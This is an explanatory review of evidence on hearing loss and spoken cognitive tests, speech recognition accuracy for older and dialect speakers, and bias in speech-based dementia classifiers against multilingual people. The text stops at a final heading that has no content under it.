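*Noise Affects Performance on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment* (Dupuis, Marchuk and Pichora-Fuller, 2016) reports an experiment in which younger adults and two groups of older adults, one with hearing loss, took the MoCA through headphones in low and high background noise. The average score was 25.7 in low noise and 22.7 in high noise. Scores fell in all three groups, so a noisy room can lower the score by several points even for a person with normal hearing. The researchers adjusted the volume to make the noisy version about equally difficult for everyone, so the experiment does not show how many more points people with hearing loss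 would lose to noise at a fixed volume.

Written tests can remove the effect of hearing more directly. In *Potential overestimation of cognitive impairment because of hearing loss*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2023) gave 63 older adults both a spoken and a written MMSE. Those with a hearing loss of 41 to 70 decibels averaged 1.8 points higher on the written test (24.34) than on the spoken one (22.55). People with milder loss scored about the same on both.

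People with mild hearing loss showed no difference between written and spoken questions. If the gain from written questions came from being able to reread them, this group should have gained too, so hearing is the more likely explanation. The gain is an average, so a clinician cannot use it to work out how many points a particular patient lost.

Amplification gave a less encouraging result. Saunders and colleagues gave the MoCA to 42 people with hearing loss, once with amplification and once without. They varied the order and used two versions of the test to limit practice effects. Regular hearing-aid users wore their own aids, and the others used a Pocketalker, a portable amplifier with headphones. Nineteen people with normal hearing took the test twice without amplification.

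| Group | Average MoCA score without amplification | Average MoCA score with amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Normal hearing | 25.9 | 26.1 (second test, also without amplification) |
| Hearing loss, Pocketalker | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| Hearing loss, own hearing aids | 22.5 | 23.1 |

Amplification did not significantly change scores, even though hearing aids raised their users' recognition of single words from 77% to 87%. One possible reason is that part of the cognitive deficit was real. Another is that the people with hearing loss could already hear the examiner well enough, because the test took place in a quiet room with a live examiner, who may have unintentionally spoken louder to people without amplification.

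Only 4 of the 22 hearing-aid users had an aid that made enough speech audible to meet the researchers' standard, and the Pocketalker made it harder to understand speech in noise. The experiment shows that wearing a hearing aid does not guarantee a fair test, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit from amplification.

Some causes of poor hearing are easy to reverse. *Considering age-related hearing loss in neuropsychological practice* cites research in which removing ear wax improved people's cognitive test scores. If a person's score rises after treatment for a blocked ear, the points they gained had probably not been lost to cognitive decline, although some of the gain may come from practice.

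### How much of the lower score is real?

The main objection to correcting scores for hearing loss is that the correction could hide disease. ACP Internist's *Hear, hear for preventing cognitive decline* describes an American study of more than 2,400 adults aged 65 and over, in which dementia was 61% more common among people with moderate to severe hearing loss than among those with normal hearing. Long-term strain from listening might explain the link by affecting the brain, though *Hearing Loss and Cognitive Impairment* calls the evidence for this limited. Reduced stimulation from sound might contribute, or a common cause such as vascular disease might damage both hearing and cognition.

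Part of the link could also be an artefact of testing. If a study identifies dementia partly from spoken tests, people who cannot hear the questions may look impaired. The same problem makes it hard to interpret studies that simply compare people with and without hearing loss. For example, Shende and Mudar (2024), in *Using the Montreal Cognitive Assessment in Mild Age-Related Hearing Loss*, found lower MoCA scores in 15 people with mild to moderate loss than in 15 matched controls. Even mild loss may interfere with the test, contrary to Kim and colleagues' result, or the two groups may have differed in cognition.

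Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by leaving out questions that depend on hearing. *Hearing loss, hearing aid use, and performance on the Montreal cognitive assessment* did this with data from HUNT, a large Norwegian health study. People with moderate or severe hearing loss scored lower than people with normal hearing, and the pattern was similar without those questions. *Effects of Hearing and Vision Impairments on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment* (Dupuis, Pichora-Fuller and colleagues, 2015) likewise found that fewer people with sensory loss passed the MoCA, even after their scores were adjusted for sensory problems.

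These results suggest, but don't prove, that some of the deficit is real. People usually still have to hear the instructions for the remaining items, and the effort of listening earlier in the test may tire them. Written tests reduce these problems. Gaeta and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which people with both dementia and hearing loss scored lower on a written MMSE than people with dementia and normal hearing. They take this as more evidence that hearing loss harms test performance, but people don't need to hear a written question, so the result fits better with a real difference in cognition between the groups.

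Hearing loss does not always come with poor cognition. In *Montreal Cognitive Assessment Hearing Impairment (MoCA-H) in brazilian portuguese*, Lazzari, Machado and colleagues (2026) gave a MoCA adapted for hearing loss to 20 healthy older adults. Those with hearing loss, all of whom used hearing aids, performed similarly to those with normal hearing in seven of eight cognitive domains. The researchers had excluded anyone with signs of cognitive decline, so the study provides little evidence of how common decline is among people with hearing loss in general.

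Studies of hearing-aid use are also inconclusive. ACP Internist reports a 2022 meta-analysis that linked hearing aids to a 19% lower risk of long-term cognitive decline. Hearing aids may protect cognition, but Saunders and colleagues point out that people with better cognition may also be more likely to notice their hearing loss and get treatment. The same meta-analysis found a 3% short-term improvement in cognitive scores among people who used hearing aids or cochlear implants, a small gain compared with the losses in the simulation experiments.

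A fixed correction for hearing loss could do harm. Suppose a service adds two points to the MoCA score of everyone with moderate hearing loss and refers anyone who scores below 26. Two people with moderate hearing loss each score 24, so the correction raises both to 26 and neither is referred. That is the right result for a healthy woman who lost two points through mishearing, but the wrong one for a man with early dementia who heard every question. The service measured hearing loss correctly in both cases, but it explains only the woman's low score.

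Repeating the test in writing or in better listening conditions would give more information about each person. If the woman scores 26 on an equivalent written test, poor hearing becomes a plausible explanation for her first result. If the man still scores 24, he needs a referral. One retest would not be conclusive in either case, because scores also vary by chance.

### Would a synthetic voice make the test harder?

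In the MMSE and MoCA experiments described here, the questions came from a human examiner, a recording of a human voice or a written form, never from a conversational AI. There is therefore very little direct evidence on how hearing loss affects cognitive scores when software runs the conversation.

The recorded tests are the closest match to a voice-based AI assessment. Participants could not see a speaker's face, and in Gaeta and colleagues' experiment they could not have a question repeated. A conversational AI can repeat an instruction on request, but people will not ask if they don't notice that they misheard "cap" as "cat".

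The voice used in the test could also affect the result. In *Recognition of synthetic speech by hearing-impaired elderly listeners*, Humes, Nelson and Pisoni found that older listeners with hearing loss recognised significantly fewer words from Votrax, an early speech synthesiser, than from natural speech. Synthetic speech can also take more effort to follow. *The impact of speech type on listening effort and intelligibility* describes an experiment in which speech from systems of around 2011 slowed listeners' reactions even without background noise.

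Newer synthetic voices can be easier to understand than human ones. Ibelings, Brand and Holube (2022) found that listeners could follow synthetic German sentences in about 1.2 decibels more noise than natural sentences. Each decibel changed recognition by about 15 percentage points, so synthetic speech could improve recognition by up to about 18 points. Listeners took about as long to start answering with synthetic speech as with natural speech, which suggests similar listening effort. AIP (2026) also reports that voice clones, which imitate a particular person from a few seconds of speech, were more intelligible in noise than human speech.

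AIP's *Take Note* (2025) describes a study in which Ye Yang and colleagues compared 4 human talkers with 12 synthetic voices from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which a health service might buy. They played the speech in noise to human listeners and to five automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems. The two sets of results correlated closely, so designers might be able to use ASR to pick out clear voices before testing them on people. Yang mentions that listeners with hearing loss could benefit from better synthetic speech in future.

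Few studies have directly measured how well older people with hearing loss understand current commercial synthetic voices in noise. An advantage these voices show among people with good hearing may not carry over to people with hearing loss. If a voice is clearer because of its crisp high-frequency consonants, a damaged ear or a phone line could remove that benefit. Adjusting the voice to a person's hearing may help. Schlittenlacher and Baer (2020), in *Text-to-speech for the hearing impaired*, found that individually amplified synthetic speech was considerably easier to understand in noise.

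Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, tested whether adults aged 54 to 79 could tell Google's synthetic voices from human ones. They removed frequencies above 4,000 hertz for some of the listeners, much as a phone line does. The older group was worse than younger adults at telling the voices apart, with or without the high frequencies. This does not fill the gap, because a person can fail to recognise a voice as artificial and still understand every word.

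Herrmann and Cui's participants heard each sentence in quiet, at a volume they had chosen, and then typed it out, mainly so that the researchers could check that they were paying attention. In the experiment with filtered speech, the researchers excluded 7 people who used hearing aids and 20 who typed 80% of the words or fewer correctly. Those exclusions make sense in a study of voice recognition, but they could remove the people who would struggle to hear an automated health call.

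## How well do these systems recognise older voices and regional dialects?

Current speech recognisers make few mistakes when an older person reads aloud in a standard variety of a major language. They make many more in spontaneous conversation, in very short answers, in some regional dialects and in the speech of people with dementia. Researchers rarely test age and dialect together, so there is little evidence on how accurately a recogniser would transcribe an 85-year-old who speaks a strong dialect.

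### What ageing does to the voice

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that older voices tend to be weaker, breathier and hoarser, sometimes with a tremor, and that older people often articulate more slowly. *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds that older people pause more and that changes in the larynx make the voice less steady. Phoneticians measure this unsteadiness as jitter (variation in pitch from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next) and shimmer (the same for loudness).

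A recogniser learns from transcribed recordings which sounds go with which words, and which words tend to follow one another. If most of the recordings come from younger adults, it learns from few examples of breathy vowels or consonants barely louder than the background noise. Lee and colleagues point out that Common Voice, a large public collection of recordings, has relatively few speakers in late old age. When the sound is unclear, the recogniser relies more on which words are likely, so it can produce a fluent sentence that the person never said.

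In one of Lee and colleagues' Korean examples, the speaker mentions picking up blood-pressure medicine (*hyeorap yak*) at the hospital. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, got one consonant wrong and wrote *gyeorap yak*, roughly "combination medicine". In a call about medicines, even a one-consonant error like this would remove the most important word.

### What an error rate can hide

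As a formula, the word error rate (WER) is:

WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

S, D and I count the substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words spoken.

If a recogniser drops "not" from the eight-word sentence "I have not fallen since my last visit", the word error rate (WER) is 1/8, or 12.5%. Changing "my" to "the" gives the same WER, but only dropping "not" reverses the answer. A recogniser can also reverse an answer by adding a negation, as in Tay and colleagues' example, where "no I can" became "no I can't".

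Because inserted words count as errors, the word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%. For Chinese, which has no spaces between words, researchers usually apply the same formula to characters and report a character error rate (CER). A recogniser with a CER of 20% is not necessarily as accurate as one with a WER of 20%.

### Two benchmarks, very different results

Tay and colleagues tested seven speech recognisers on their benchmark WildASR in March 2026. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recognisers on about ten hours of older people's English and 16 on about ten hours of older people's Chinese. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for older people's English and the character error rate (CER) for older people's Chinese.

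| | WildASR, English | GigaSpeechBench, English | WildASR, Chinese | GigaSpeechBench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recogniser | 0.2% (Whisper large-v3) | 13.5% (Qwen3-ASR-1.7B) | 18.6% (Qwen2-Audio) | 9.1% (Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus) |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.2% | 16.7% | 34.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 1.1% | 36.9% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Worst recogniser | 2.9% (Nova 2) | 36.9% (GPT-4o Transcribe) | 52.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 49.2% (NVIDIA NeMo) |

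Whisper large-v3 made almost no errors on older English speakers in WildASR but got about one word in six wrong in GigaSpeechBench. Differences between the recordings explain much of this gap. WildASR counts English speakers as older from the age of 50, and Tay and colleagues removed recordings in which dialect or other factors might confuse the results. GigaSpeechBench uses spontaneous speech from online videos, with natural background noise and some overlapping voices. Spontaneous speech is harder to recognise at any age. On general English recordings, the seven recognisers Tay and colleagues tested had average error rates of 4.1% on read speech and 19.9% on conversation.

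Lee and colleagues report a baseline word error rate of 4.1% for Whisper large-v3 on English speakers aged 70 and over, across 12 regional accents. This is a more realistic figure for older people reading aloud carefully.

GigaSpeechBench has no matched set of younger adults, so it cannot show how much of the error comes from age. The nearest comparison is its collection of English videos on 12 specialist subjects, such as medicine and law, where Whisper large-v3 had word error rates of 5.7% to 13.6%. The model's 16.7% error rate on older speakers is higher, but the topics and recording conditions also differ.

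In WildASR, the difference between English and Chinese also has several possible causes. The Chinese recordings come from conversations between very old people, and some of the recognisers probably had less Chinese training data. The wording of the instruction mattered too. When Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the same transcription request, the standard deviation of its error rate was 8.3 percentage points for older Chinese speakers and at most 0.6 points for English.

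Poor recordings are not the main problem, because people who transcribed samples from WildASR had an average error rate of only 4.7%.

An error rate like those in GigaSpeechBench could greatly affect a cognitive test score. If a woman names 18 animals in a minute and the recogniser misses one in six, she scores 15 instead of 18. The real loss could be larger, because single animal names give the recogniser less context than a conversation, or smaller, because they belong to a predictable category.

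### Do errors keep rising with age?

According to *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), earlier research has usually found that recognisers do worst with children, best with adults below old age, and somewhere in between with teenagers and older adults. But Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that studies have had conflicting results on whether recognisers are more or less accurate for older adults than for younger ones.

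Few studies separate people in their seventies from people in their nineties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WildElder*, did so with Mandarin speech from 619 online videos. They trained a recogniser called Conformer-WenetSpeech further on part of the collection and tested it on other speakers:

| Age | Test sentences | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | 1,477 | 12.9% |
| 75–80 | 383 | 16.2% |
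| 80–85 | 380 | 12.8% |
| 85–90 | 130 | 20.1% |
| 90–95 | 30 | 24.4% |

Errors were much more common among speakers over 85, but did not rise steadily between ages 70 and 85. The increase after 85 is based on only 160 sentences, which could come from a few people who were hard to understand for reasons other than age. The annotators also had to estimate speakers' ages from the videos and their descriptions.

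The difference between the sexes is based on more data, with more than 1,100 sentences from each. The error rate was 16.9% for men and 10.4% for women. Wang and colleagues suggest that older men's voices vary more, but they do not report results by sex within each age group, so an age difference between the men and women could have contributed.

### Errors in the speech of people with dementia

In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 83 older Americans who read commands to Amazon's Alexa over a video call. Everyone read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain the results. The word error rate (WER) averaged about 12% for the 30 people with normal cognition, 14% for the 28 with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 32% for the 25 with dementia.

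The difference between the groups with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and normal cognition was not statistically significant, but the study may have been too small, or its task too easy, to detect one. Cohn and colleagues expect larger differences in spontaneous speech, where people have to find their own words. They assigned people to the MCI group by their scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, without a clinical diagnosis. An earlier study they cite, which also used read commands, found a word error rate of 27% for people with MCI and 22% for people with normal cognition.

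The recognisers were Whisper's small and medium versions, which can run on a laptop and so keep health data private. The researchers' statistical estimates imply that dementia added about 22 percentage points to the small model's word error rate but only about 6 points to the medium model's, after adjusting for age and other characteristics. They did not test the more accurate large version, so a service that uses it might see a smaller gap between speakers with and without dementia.

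Cohn and colleagues also looked for voice features that predicted errors. As expected, quieter speech and greater shimmer went with a higher WER. Surprisingly, so did a smaller share of silence in the recording. People with dementia paused less than the other groups. The task may explain the link between silence and errors, because speakers should pause after the wake word "Alexa", and those who ran it into the command may have been harder to transcribe. The result doesn't suggest that pausing helps in ordinary conversation.

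The word error rate leaves out the worst failures. Two participants with dementia had such trouble saying the wake word that they completed only a few commands, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. In a phone assessment, the error rate would also omit anyone who gave no usable answers.

Classifiers can also use recognition errors as evidence of dementia. Cohn and colleagues cite a study in which classifiers detected dementia better from transcripts with errors than from perfect ones. A dialect or a weak voice also causes errors, so a classifier that has learned this pattern could flag a healthy person. Correcting the transcript would not remove every bias, because some classifiers also use the sound of the voice.

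### Short answers and invented sentences

Health questions often get answers of one to three words, which are hard for a speech recogniser to transcribe. On English recordings of fewer than six words, the seven recognisers in WildASR had word error rates between 38.7% and 73.9%. Tay and colleagues did not select these speakers by age. They suggest that the errors occur because short clips contain too little sound evidence, many developers remove such clips from training data, and some recognisers add a plausible continuation.

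van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, found such errors in a setting close to a voice assessment. Ten Dutch people aged 65 and over talked for five to ten minutes each with Welzijn.AI, a chatbot that asks about quality of life and frailty. The best recogniser, Whisper large-v3, had a WER of only 6%, ignoring punctuation and fillers such as "uh". The sample contained just 11 minutes of speech, and the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting that same model's output, which may have favoured it.

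Some errors replaced the whole answer. When one person said "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), an older version of Whisper transcribed it as a ten-word sentence thanking people for watching, which gives a word error rate (WER) of 500%. Whisper probably learned the phrase from video transcripts in its training data. A faster version, large-v3-turbo, turned "too complicated again" into "yes it is very well". A clinician would probably notice a message to video viewers in a frailty assessment, but could easily mistake "yes it is very well" for a real answer.

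### How a dialect differs in sounds, words and grammar

Dialect differences in sounds, words and grammar cause different kinds of recognition errors. For example, a Scottish man may answer a question about falls with "aye", which means "yes" but sounds the same as "I".

*A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) compares how well the speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 handles different kinds of dialect words. When a dialect word differed from standard German only in pronunciation or word form, the recogniser got it right 75% of the time, compared with 86% for words that were the same in both. When the dialect used a different word, the recogniser got it wrong 63% of the time. It often kept dialect grammar as spoken. About 27% of its errors came from misplaced word boundaries.

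Grammar mattered more in a study of African American English. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, analysed 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. They compared two common features of the dialect:

- Some speakers simplify the consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'". This made the recogniser more likely to get that word wrong, but raised the WER of the whole utterance by at most about 3 percentage points.
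- Some speakers leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Utterances with this feature had a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than utterances that included the verb.

When both features occurred together, their effects added up, and neither clearly made the other worse. The recognisers were old or very small, so the figures don't show how often a current commercial system fails. Whisper's smallest English version had the lowest overall word error rate, at 28.5%. Larger models within the same family made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each dialect feature did not consistently shrink.

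A small difference in pronunciation can matter if it affects an important word. If a woman pronounces "slipped" as "slip", the recogniser may write "I slip in the bath", which could refer to a past fall or a general risk.

For dialects that differ greatly from the standard language, the choice of recogniser can matter more than any other factor. Tu and colleagues tested six Chinese dialects:

| Dialect | Character error rate, FunASR-Realtime | Character error rate, Whisper large-v3 |
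|---|---|---|
| Yue (Cantonese) | 6.1% | 39.8% |
| Wu | 17.0% | 73.3% |
| Xiang | 19.9% | 60.6% |
| Jin | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Min | 27.7% | 69.1% |
| Gan | 43.2% | 66.1% |

FunASR-Realtime had the lowest error rate on all six. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops the system. Some of the errors may be spelling differences, because several dialects have no standard written form and a recogniser can write the right syllable with a different character. For Min, the reference text was a Mandarin translation, so a faithful transcript of the dialect could count as wrong.

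Speech recognisers also handle some accents of widely spoken languages poorly. Of the 15 recognisers that Tu and colleagues tested on six English accents, 12 did worst on Scottish English. The lowest word error rate any recogniser achieved was 23.7% for Scottish English, compared with 7.0% for Indian English. The recordings for each accent come from different videos, so noise and subject matter may account for part of the difference.

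### Is the dialect gap closing?

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognisers made roughly twice as many errors for Black Americans as for white Americans. Those systems are now obsolete, but newer ones have not reliably removed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The gap between a standard accent and the accent with the highest error rate shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

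One of those two sets covers accents of Britain and Ireland. In that set, the word error rate (WER) was on average 9 points higher for Irish English than for standard southern British English. The others consist mainly of people speaking English as a second language. The results are therefore somewhat encouraging for regional accents of English, at least in read sentences, but they don't show the same progress for dialects with different words and grammar.

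### Age and dialect are rarely tested together

Only a few studies of bias in speech recognition combine demographic groups, according to *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*. Recent collections of older speech rarely fill the gap:

- WildASR deliberately excludes dialect from its recordings of older people.
- GigaSpeechBench tests older speech and dialects separately.
- WildElder labels the strength of each speaker's accent, but Wang and colleagues do not report errors by accent.
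- Lee and colleagues' recordings cover several regions of South Korea, but they report only overall results.

An older study, *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), suggests that in Dutch, a speaker's region affects recognition more for older people than for younger people. Among older people reading aloud, the word error rate (WER) ranged from 17.0% in the best-recognised region of the Netherlands to 35.7% in the worst, a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap was only 5 or 6 points among children and teenagers, probably because older people have stronger regional accents. A test on teenage dialect speakers could therefore badly underestimate the problem for older ones.

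*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) reports more errors for younger speakers than for older ones, perhaps because the younger speakers used more of the dialect features that recognisers handle badly. Designers therefore cannot reliably estimate the error rate for a particular community by adding an average penalty for age to one for dialect.

The missing research would need many participants. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in word error rate takes about 35 speakers per group, assuming typical variation between speakers. A study that combined two age groups, four dialects and both sexes would have 16 groups and need about 560 people. Longer recordings would not make up for having fewer people, because the uncertainty comes mainly from differences between individuals.

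### When the system stops listening too soon

If endpointing, the detection of when a speaker has finished, is too quick, the system may cut off the second half of an answer from a person who speaks slowly and pauses between phrases. Even a perfect recogniser could not transcribe the missing words, because it would never receive them.

*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measures the trade-off between interruptions and slow replies in Turkish conversations. Half of the pauses within a speaker's turn lasted at least 0.5 seconds, so a system that replied after 0.5 seconds of silence would interrupt at about half of them. To interrupt at no more than 10%, the system had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn. A model that also considered the words shortened the wait by only about 0.1 seconds.

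The more often a person pauses during an answer, the more likely the system is to interrupt them. If each pause has a 10% chance of triggering an interruption, a person who pauses five times has a 41% chance of being interrupted at least once. The Turkish figures are not from a study of older people, and someone with longer pauses would be interrupted more often at the same setting. Cohn and colleagues recommend waiting longer for people with dementia because they speak more slowly, but did not measure how often a system interrupted them.

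Systems that use language as well as silence make fewer mistakes about when a speaker has finished. *TurnBench* (2026) reports that detectors based only on sound made this judgement too early. OpenAI's two modes, which differ only in how they detect the end of a speaker's turn, had very different false-alarm rates.

Language cues help a system recognise that a speaker hasn't finished when the sentence is obviously incomplete, such as "I fell when I was". They help much less in a cognitive test. If a man says "dog, cat, horse" and then pauses, he may have finished or may be searching for the next animal, and the system cannot tell which from the words alone.

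An early cut-off can cause errors in the transcript of the speech that the system did capture. Tay and colleagues cut recordings off in the middle of a sentence or word and found that recognisers sometimes added an ending that was not in the recording. When they inserted three or five short bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech, the average word error rate for conversational English rose from 19.9% to 87.6%, although the words were unchanged. Real pauses may cause fewer errors, but a person who stops to think while a fan hums in the background creates a similar gap.

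Standard word error rates (WER) mostly miss endpointing failures, such as cutting off a speaker who pauses. For GigaSpeechBench and WildElder, people divided the recordings into utterances before the recognisers transcribed them. A health service that chooses a recogniser by its WER therefore still has to test whether the whole system lets slow speakers finish. Waiting longer and asking speakers to confirm their answers can help, but these changes to the conversation's design don't improve the recogniser.

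### How much does more training help?

Developers can continue training an existing recogniser on speech from the people it serves, which engineers call fine-tuning. The table shows some measured gains:

| Training data | Recogniser and test speakers | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Mandarin speech (Wang and colleagues) | Conformer-WenetSpeech, aged 70 and over | 16.4% CER | 13.5% CER |
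| Older Mandarin speech (Wang and colleagues) | Whisper medium, aged 70 and over | 23.4% CER | 16.1% CER |
| Real and synthetic older speech (Lee and colleagues) | Whisper large-v3, English, aged 70 and over | 4.1% WER | 2.1% WER |
| Real and synthetic older speech (Lee and colleagues) | Whisper large-v3, Korean, aged 75 and over | 11.6% WER | 4.8% WER |

Wang and colleagues used about 27 hours of training speech, which was enough to improve an existing recogniser but far too little to train a good one from scratch. The best model they trained that way had a character error rate of 31.7%.

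Lee and colleagues created their synthetic speech by using a language model to rewrite each transcript as an older person might say it, then a text-to-speech program to read the result in a voice modelled on an older speaker. Adding these recordings helped more than altering the real ones. SpecAugment, a standard method that hides parts of the sound during training, reduced the word error rate only to 3.6% in English and 10.1% in Korean.

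The English test had only 299 utterances. Lee and colleagues describe how they divided the utterances between training and testing, but not whether any speakers appeared in both sets. If some did, the gains could be smaller for new patients. The language model also produced stereotypes, such as replacing "children" with "grandchildren". Training on such sentences could make a recogniser more likely to write "grandchildren" when an older person says something else.

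A speech recogniser fine-tuned on older speakers can be less accurate than a good general one. In van Dijk and colleagues' test, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on older Dutch speakers had a word error rate of 14%, compared with 6% for the standard large-v3 model. A health service should therefore compare a specialised recogniser with the best general one on recordings of its own patients.

Fine-tuning a speech recogniser may most help people whose speech is least intelligible. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) describes a test on 124 new speakers with speech impairments, in which fine-tuning removed 20% of the errors in the mildest group and 41% in the most severe. In the most severe group, the character error rate fell from 51.9% to 30.6%, which is still too high for an unsupervised health assessment.

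The same research shows how a test can exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned recogniser had a CER of 2.6% when new speakers said sentences from the training data, but 6.4% when the sentences were also new. The groups differed in other ways too, so training on the same sentences may not explain the whole difference. A health service that tests its recogniser only on scripted answers could still overestimate how accurately it will transcribe people describing a fall in their own words.

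Balancing training data across dialects may not be enough to make recognition equally accurate for all of them. Mojarad and Tang cite research on Irish in which a recogniser trained on equal amounts of each dialect still performed unequally across them. They recommend choosing training examples for the features that cause errors, such as missing verbs, but did not test this.

A recogniser can also adapt to one person's speech. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people with dementia could read a few phrases when they first use a system, and that relatives could later correct its transcripts. They cite evidence that such adaptation reduces errors for people with unusual speech, but did not measure whether it does so for people with dementia. Reading phrases aloud would exclude people who cannot see or read them, so a phone service might have to ask people to repeat spoken phrases, which requires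 adequate hearing.

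## Why can accent or second-language speech be scored as cognitive impairment?

A speech classifier learns which features were associated with a diagnosis in its training recordings, then checks for them in new speakers. Long pauses and simple sentences can be signs of dementia in a lifelong English speaker, but they are ordinary in someone who learned English as an adult. In a large British study, classifiers flagged about a third of healthy multilingual people as impaired, compared with 13% of healthy people who spoke only English. Researchers know much less about native speakers of regional dialects.

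### How a speech classifier works

Developers start with recordings of people whose diagnosis they know. Software converts each recording into numbers called features, which describe its timing, pitch, vocabulary and grammar. A training program then sets the weight of each feature so that the results match the diagnoses as closely as possible.

Suppose a very simple classifier uses only the average pause. After training, it might estimate the probability of impairment, p, as:

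p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 3 × (average pause in seconds)

The classifier gives someone whose pauses average 0.8 seconds a 17% probability of cognitive impairment, and someone whose pauses average 1.4 seconds a 55% probability. With a cut-off of 50%, it flags the second person, whether the pauses come from memory loss or from translating from Urdu.

Real classifiers combine many more features. A language model can also learn directly from labelled transcripts, without a list of features, which makes it harder to find out what its result depends on. In either case, the same feature can have different causes:

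| Feature | Possible sign of decline | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long pauses | Losing a familiar word | Searching for the word in a second language |
| Few different words, short sentences | Loss of vocabulary and grammar the person once had | The level of English the person reached |
| Unusual pitch movement | Less control over intonation | Intonation from another language or dialect |
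| Few answers in a fluency task | Difficulty searching memory | Knowing the animals' names mainly in another language |

Second-language speech can resemble the speech of people with dementia closely enough to mislead a classifier. *Speech Analytics for the Detection of Neurological Conditions* (Schmück, 2025) found that second-language English speech measured closer to that of native speakers with dementia than to that of healthy native speakers, especially in vocabulary and grammar. *Forgotten Words* (2026), a study of Filipino and English speech, warns that switching between the two languages may also alter the signals that dementia classifiers use.

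A classifier can also learn to recognise a language instead of a disease. *The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 2,058 people speaking English, Spanish or Mandarin, and every Mandarin speaker was labelled as having mild cognitive impairment. A classifier could label all of these speakers correctly by recognising Mandarin, but it would then also flag every healthy Mandarin speaker as impaired.

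### The Sheffield study of multilingual speakers

The most direct evidence comes from CognoMemory (formerly CognoSpeak), an online tool in which a virtual agent asks 14 questions covering memory, recent news and schooling, and classifiers analyse the spoken answers. The tool also includes fluency, picture-description and reading tasks. In *Can we trust AI to detect healthy multilingual English speakers*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) analysed 263 hours of speech from 1,395 people in the UK.

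The main training group consisted of 56 people with dementia, 150 with MCI and 768 without impairment, all of whom spoke only English. The researchers tested the classifiers on six healthy groups. Four were multilingual and came from community centres in Sheffield and Bradford. The table shows how the most accurate classifiers, which were language models working from transcripts, labelled them.

| Healthy group | People | Average age | Labelled MCI | Labelled dementia | False positive rate |
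|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, younger | 163 | 48 | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| English only, older | 56 | 83 | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| Somali | 54 | 41 | 25% | 12% | 37% |
| Chinese | 47 | 56 | 18% | 10% | 28% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 24% | 7% | 31% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 10% | 25% | 35% |

Overall, multilingual speakers were 2.5 times as likely as English-only speakers to get a false positive (33% compared with 13%). Age does not explain the difference, because the multilingual groups were much younger than the older English-only group and still had about twice its false positive rate. The gap was statistically significant for the questions about recent news and schooling, the two fluency tasks and the reading task.

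Transcription errors do not seem to be the main cause. Pahar and colleagues compared three speech recognisers (Whisper, Wav2Vec 2.0 and NeMo) and found no significant difference in word error rate between monolingual and multilingual speakers. The comparison was weak for some groups because, for example, only 14 of the 101 South Asian participants had manual transcripts. Whisper did noticeably worse with Somali speakers, but the classifiers used transcripts from NeMo, which was more consistent.

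The content of the answers may have contributed to the gap. People with dementia often named places when talking about the news and their schooldays, and so did healthy South Asian participants, who mentioned Pakistan and Lahore. Other healthy participants also named public figures such as prime ministers. A classifier could have learned that place names without politicians suggest dementia. Pahar and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test whether removing such words would narrow the gap.

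Classifiers that used only the sound of the voice showed no significant gap between the language groups. But they correctly identified only 67% of healthy people as unimpaired on average, and their results were more equal partly because they wrongly flagged more English-only speakers as impaired.

The researchers also trained classifiers on DementiaBank, a public collection widely used in this field, and tested them on the picture-description task. They correctly classified 70% of healthy monolingual speakers and 58% of healthy multilingual speakers as healthy. This time even the sound-based classifier showed a significant gap. Pahar and colleagues conclude that DementiaBank strengthened the bias. False positives became more common in both groups, but the 12-point gap was smaller than the 20-point gap in the main test, though the two aren't directly comparable because the main test used all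 14 questions.

Another model predicted MMSE scores from speech, with a typical error of 2.4 points for multilingual speakers and 1.5 for monolingual speakers. These figures don't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. The "true" scores were also converted from MoCA results, which can underestimate the cognitive ability of people who take the test in a second language.

### What the study could not measure

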